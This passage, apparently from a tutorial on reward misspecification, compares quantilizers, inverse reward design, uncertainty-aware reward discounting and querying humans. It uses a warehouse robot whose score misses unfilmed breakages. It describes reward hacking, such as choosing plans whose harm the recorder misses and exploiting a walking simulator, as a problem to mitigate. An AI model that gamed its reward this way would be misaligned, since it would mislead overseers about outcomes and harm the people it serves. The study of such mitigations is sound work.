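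Quantilizers are also vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors, although they limit the resulting harm. Kwa and colleagues analyse a system that accepts any option scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted options returns to that of the trusted policy as the threshold rises, because the highest scores come almost entirely from errors.

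### Treating the written score as evidence

These methods weaken the score's influence without changing the score. Inverse reward design does this by changing how the system interprets the score. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that designers write a score with particular situations in mind. The score probably leads to good behaviour in those situations, but it may provide very little information about what the designers want in new ones.

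The system therefore considers a range of possible true objectives and asks how likely the designers would have been to write this score if each one were correct. The method assumes that this likelihood is proportional to

exp(k × true reward of the behaviour the score produces in training)

where a larger k means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into a probability for each objective.

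Suppose the warehouse owners wrote their score when only plans A and B existed, and the recorder filmed both routes. The robot considers three objectives, which it thinks equally likely at first. Either every breakage costs 2, or only breakages on filmed routes do, or breakages don't matter at all. The written score led to plan A. With k = 1, and a choice between a score that leads to plan A and one that leads to plan B, the probabilities become the following:

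| Possible true objective | Probability | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every breakage costs 2 | 49.5% | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Only breakages on filmed routes cost 2 | 49.5% | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Breakages don't matter | 1% | 6 | 10 | 9 |

The robot has nearly ruled out that breakages don't matter, since an owner who believed that would have written a score that led to plan B. But it can't tell the other two objectives apart, because both lead to the same behaviour in the original warehouse. That leaves it uncertain about what it needs to know to evaluate plan C.

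Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. If it maximised its average estimate of true reward, it would pick plan C, which averages 6.03 against plan A's 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case. Across the three objectives, the lowest value is 6 for plan A, 4 for plan B and 3 for plan C, so the robot picks plan A.

A worst-case comparison also needs a common zero point. If the first objective gave every plan 10 extra points, it would still rank the plans in the same order, but the worst cases would become 6, 4 and 9, and the robot would pick plan C. Measuring each objective's values relative to some reference fixes this. The system's behaviour in training worked best of the references that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried. In the warehouse, this would mean subtracting plan A's value under each objective, which would make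 plan A the best choice again.

### A robot that has never seen lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a score for a world that is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, without considering lava. The test world contains 5 percent lava, which the true objective penalises.

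In the simpler tests, the robot had a sensor reading for each kind of terrain, including lava. A robot that took the written score literally could drive through the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot avoided the lava because any score for it would have produced the same behaviour in training. In another version, the robot had two sets of sensors that always agreed in training. When it later encountered lava, one set read it as the target and the other read it as grass. The literal robot could head for the lava, while the robot using inverse reward design preferred the target on which both sets agreed.

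In the harder tests, the robot received only 50 raw measurements for each square, none of which directly identified lava. The robot using inverse reward design still avoided lava when the designer's score was a direct function of these measurements. Both it and the literal robot did worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot was more likely to enter lava because the program could label lava as a target. Inverse reward design had a harder inference to make because it had to explain behaviour planned on the program's labels using a simple function of the raw measurements.

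The method avoids anything the designers didn't consider, good or bad, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. The experiments used small worlds and simple objectives because the system has to solve a planning problem many times to work out the probabilities.

A more basic limitation is that the true objective, or something close to it, has to be among those the system considers. If the warehouse robot could not represent an unfilmed breakage, it would never consider the first objective in the table. The other two both score plan C at 9, so the robot would choose it without treating it as risky. The method also assumes that designers' errors are random, so it does not account for designers who make the same mistake systematically.

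### Discounting uncertain rewards

A more recent proposal applies caution during training itself. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five estimators of an action's value and collects reward ratings from three simulated people. With the paper's default settings, the system picks the action with the highest

average estimated value / (1 + σ₁ + σ₂)

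where σ₁ is the standard deviation among the estimators and σ₂ is the standard deviation among the raters. An action worth 10 on average, with a total standard deviation of 4, counts as 2, so the system would prefer one that everyone agrees is worth 3.

The main tests used grids with traps that gave a visible reward but were bad under the true objective. On the largest grid, the method reduced visits to the traps by 93.6 percent compared with a standard learning algorithm. Measuring uncertainty without acting on it helped much less. On the smallest grid, the standard algorithm visited the trap 16.2 times per run, a system that measured both kinds of disagreement but did not act on them visited it 13.5 times, and the full method almost never visited it.

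It is less clear how well the method did the task. On the smallest grid, its average true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the standard system. Each step reduced the return by 0.1 and a run lasted at most 40 steps, so an agent that wandered without reaching the goal would also get −4.0. The visible return of 9.1 suggests that the agent did reach the goal, which was worth 10. The paper also reports a gap of 3.2 between the true and visible returns, but these figures differ by 13.1.

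The method assumes that a reward is more likely to be wrong where estimates of it differ. That assumption was partly built into the simulation, because one of the three raters gave much noisier ratings in the traps than elsewhere. Real raters could all make the same mistake. If three people judged plan C from the breakage record, they would all approve of it, and the method would apply no discount for disagreement.

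The formula also makes a harm count for less the more uncertain it is. If an action's estimated value is −10 and the total standard deviation is 4, the action scores −2, which is better than the score of an action whose value is certain to be −3. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers an action's score only when the estimated value is positive, but a combined objective is negative whenever the penalty outweighs the performance. A designer could avoid this by subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty instead of dividing by it, though Singha argues that subtraction makes training less stable.

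In a simulated walking task, the method kept its return at about 110, while standard algorithms reached about 350. Singha attributes the difference to exploitation of the simulator, because a reference policy trained to walk without jerky movements averaged 108. If some of the extra return came from better walking, the method lost that too. Training also took two to three times the computing resources.

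### Asking people, and what caution costs

Marklund and colleagues recommend research on systems that keep learning what people want after deployment. Such a system could get feedback on what it does, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn from its surroundings what people care about.

This could greatly reduce how much information people have to provide. In the earlier example with a million groups of outcomes, the designer needed about 2.33 bits for each group. If the system can already identify the attainable group, it might need only the 2.33 bits for that one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important, and their method would identify what to ask. In the warehouse example, the designer only has to tell the robot whether an unfilmed breakage matters.

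Asking is useful when caution turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose the goods on plan C's route are due to be scrapped, so the owners don't mind the breakages and the plan is worth 9 to them. The table gives the average true value of each approach when those breakages matter and when they don't.

| Approach | Breakages on plan C's route matter | They don't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the score | 3 | 9 |
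| Trusted policy | 5.39 | 5.45 |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 5.59 | 5.91 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Inverse reward design, worst case | 6 | 6 |
| Ask the owners and get a correct answer | 6 | 9 |

The cautious methods all avoid most of the loss from plan C when the breakages matter, but miss most of the gain when the breakages don't matter. Only the robot that asks does as well as possible in both cases, apart from the time the owners spend answering.

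The last row depends on the owners answering correctly, which they can do if they know what happens on the unfilmed route. If the robot instead asks them to rate plan C's results from a record that shows nine deliveries and no breakages, they will approve the plan. Asking again won't help, because every rating relies on the same record. A robot that learns from those ratings will become more confident in plan C, and the owners will get 3.
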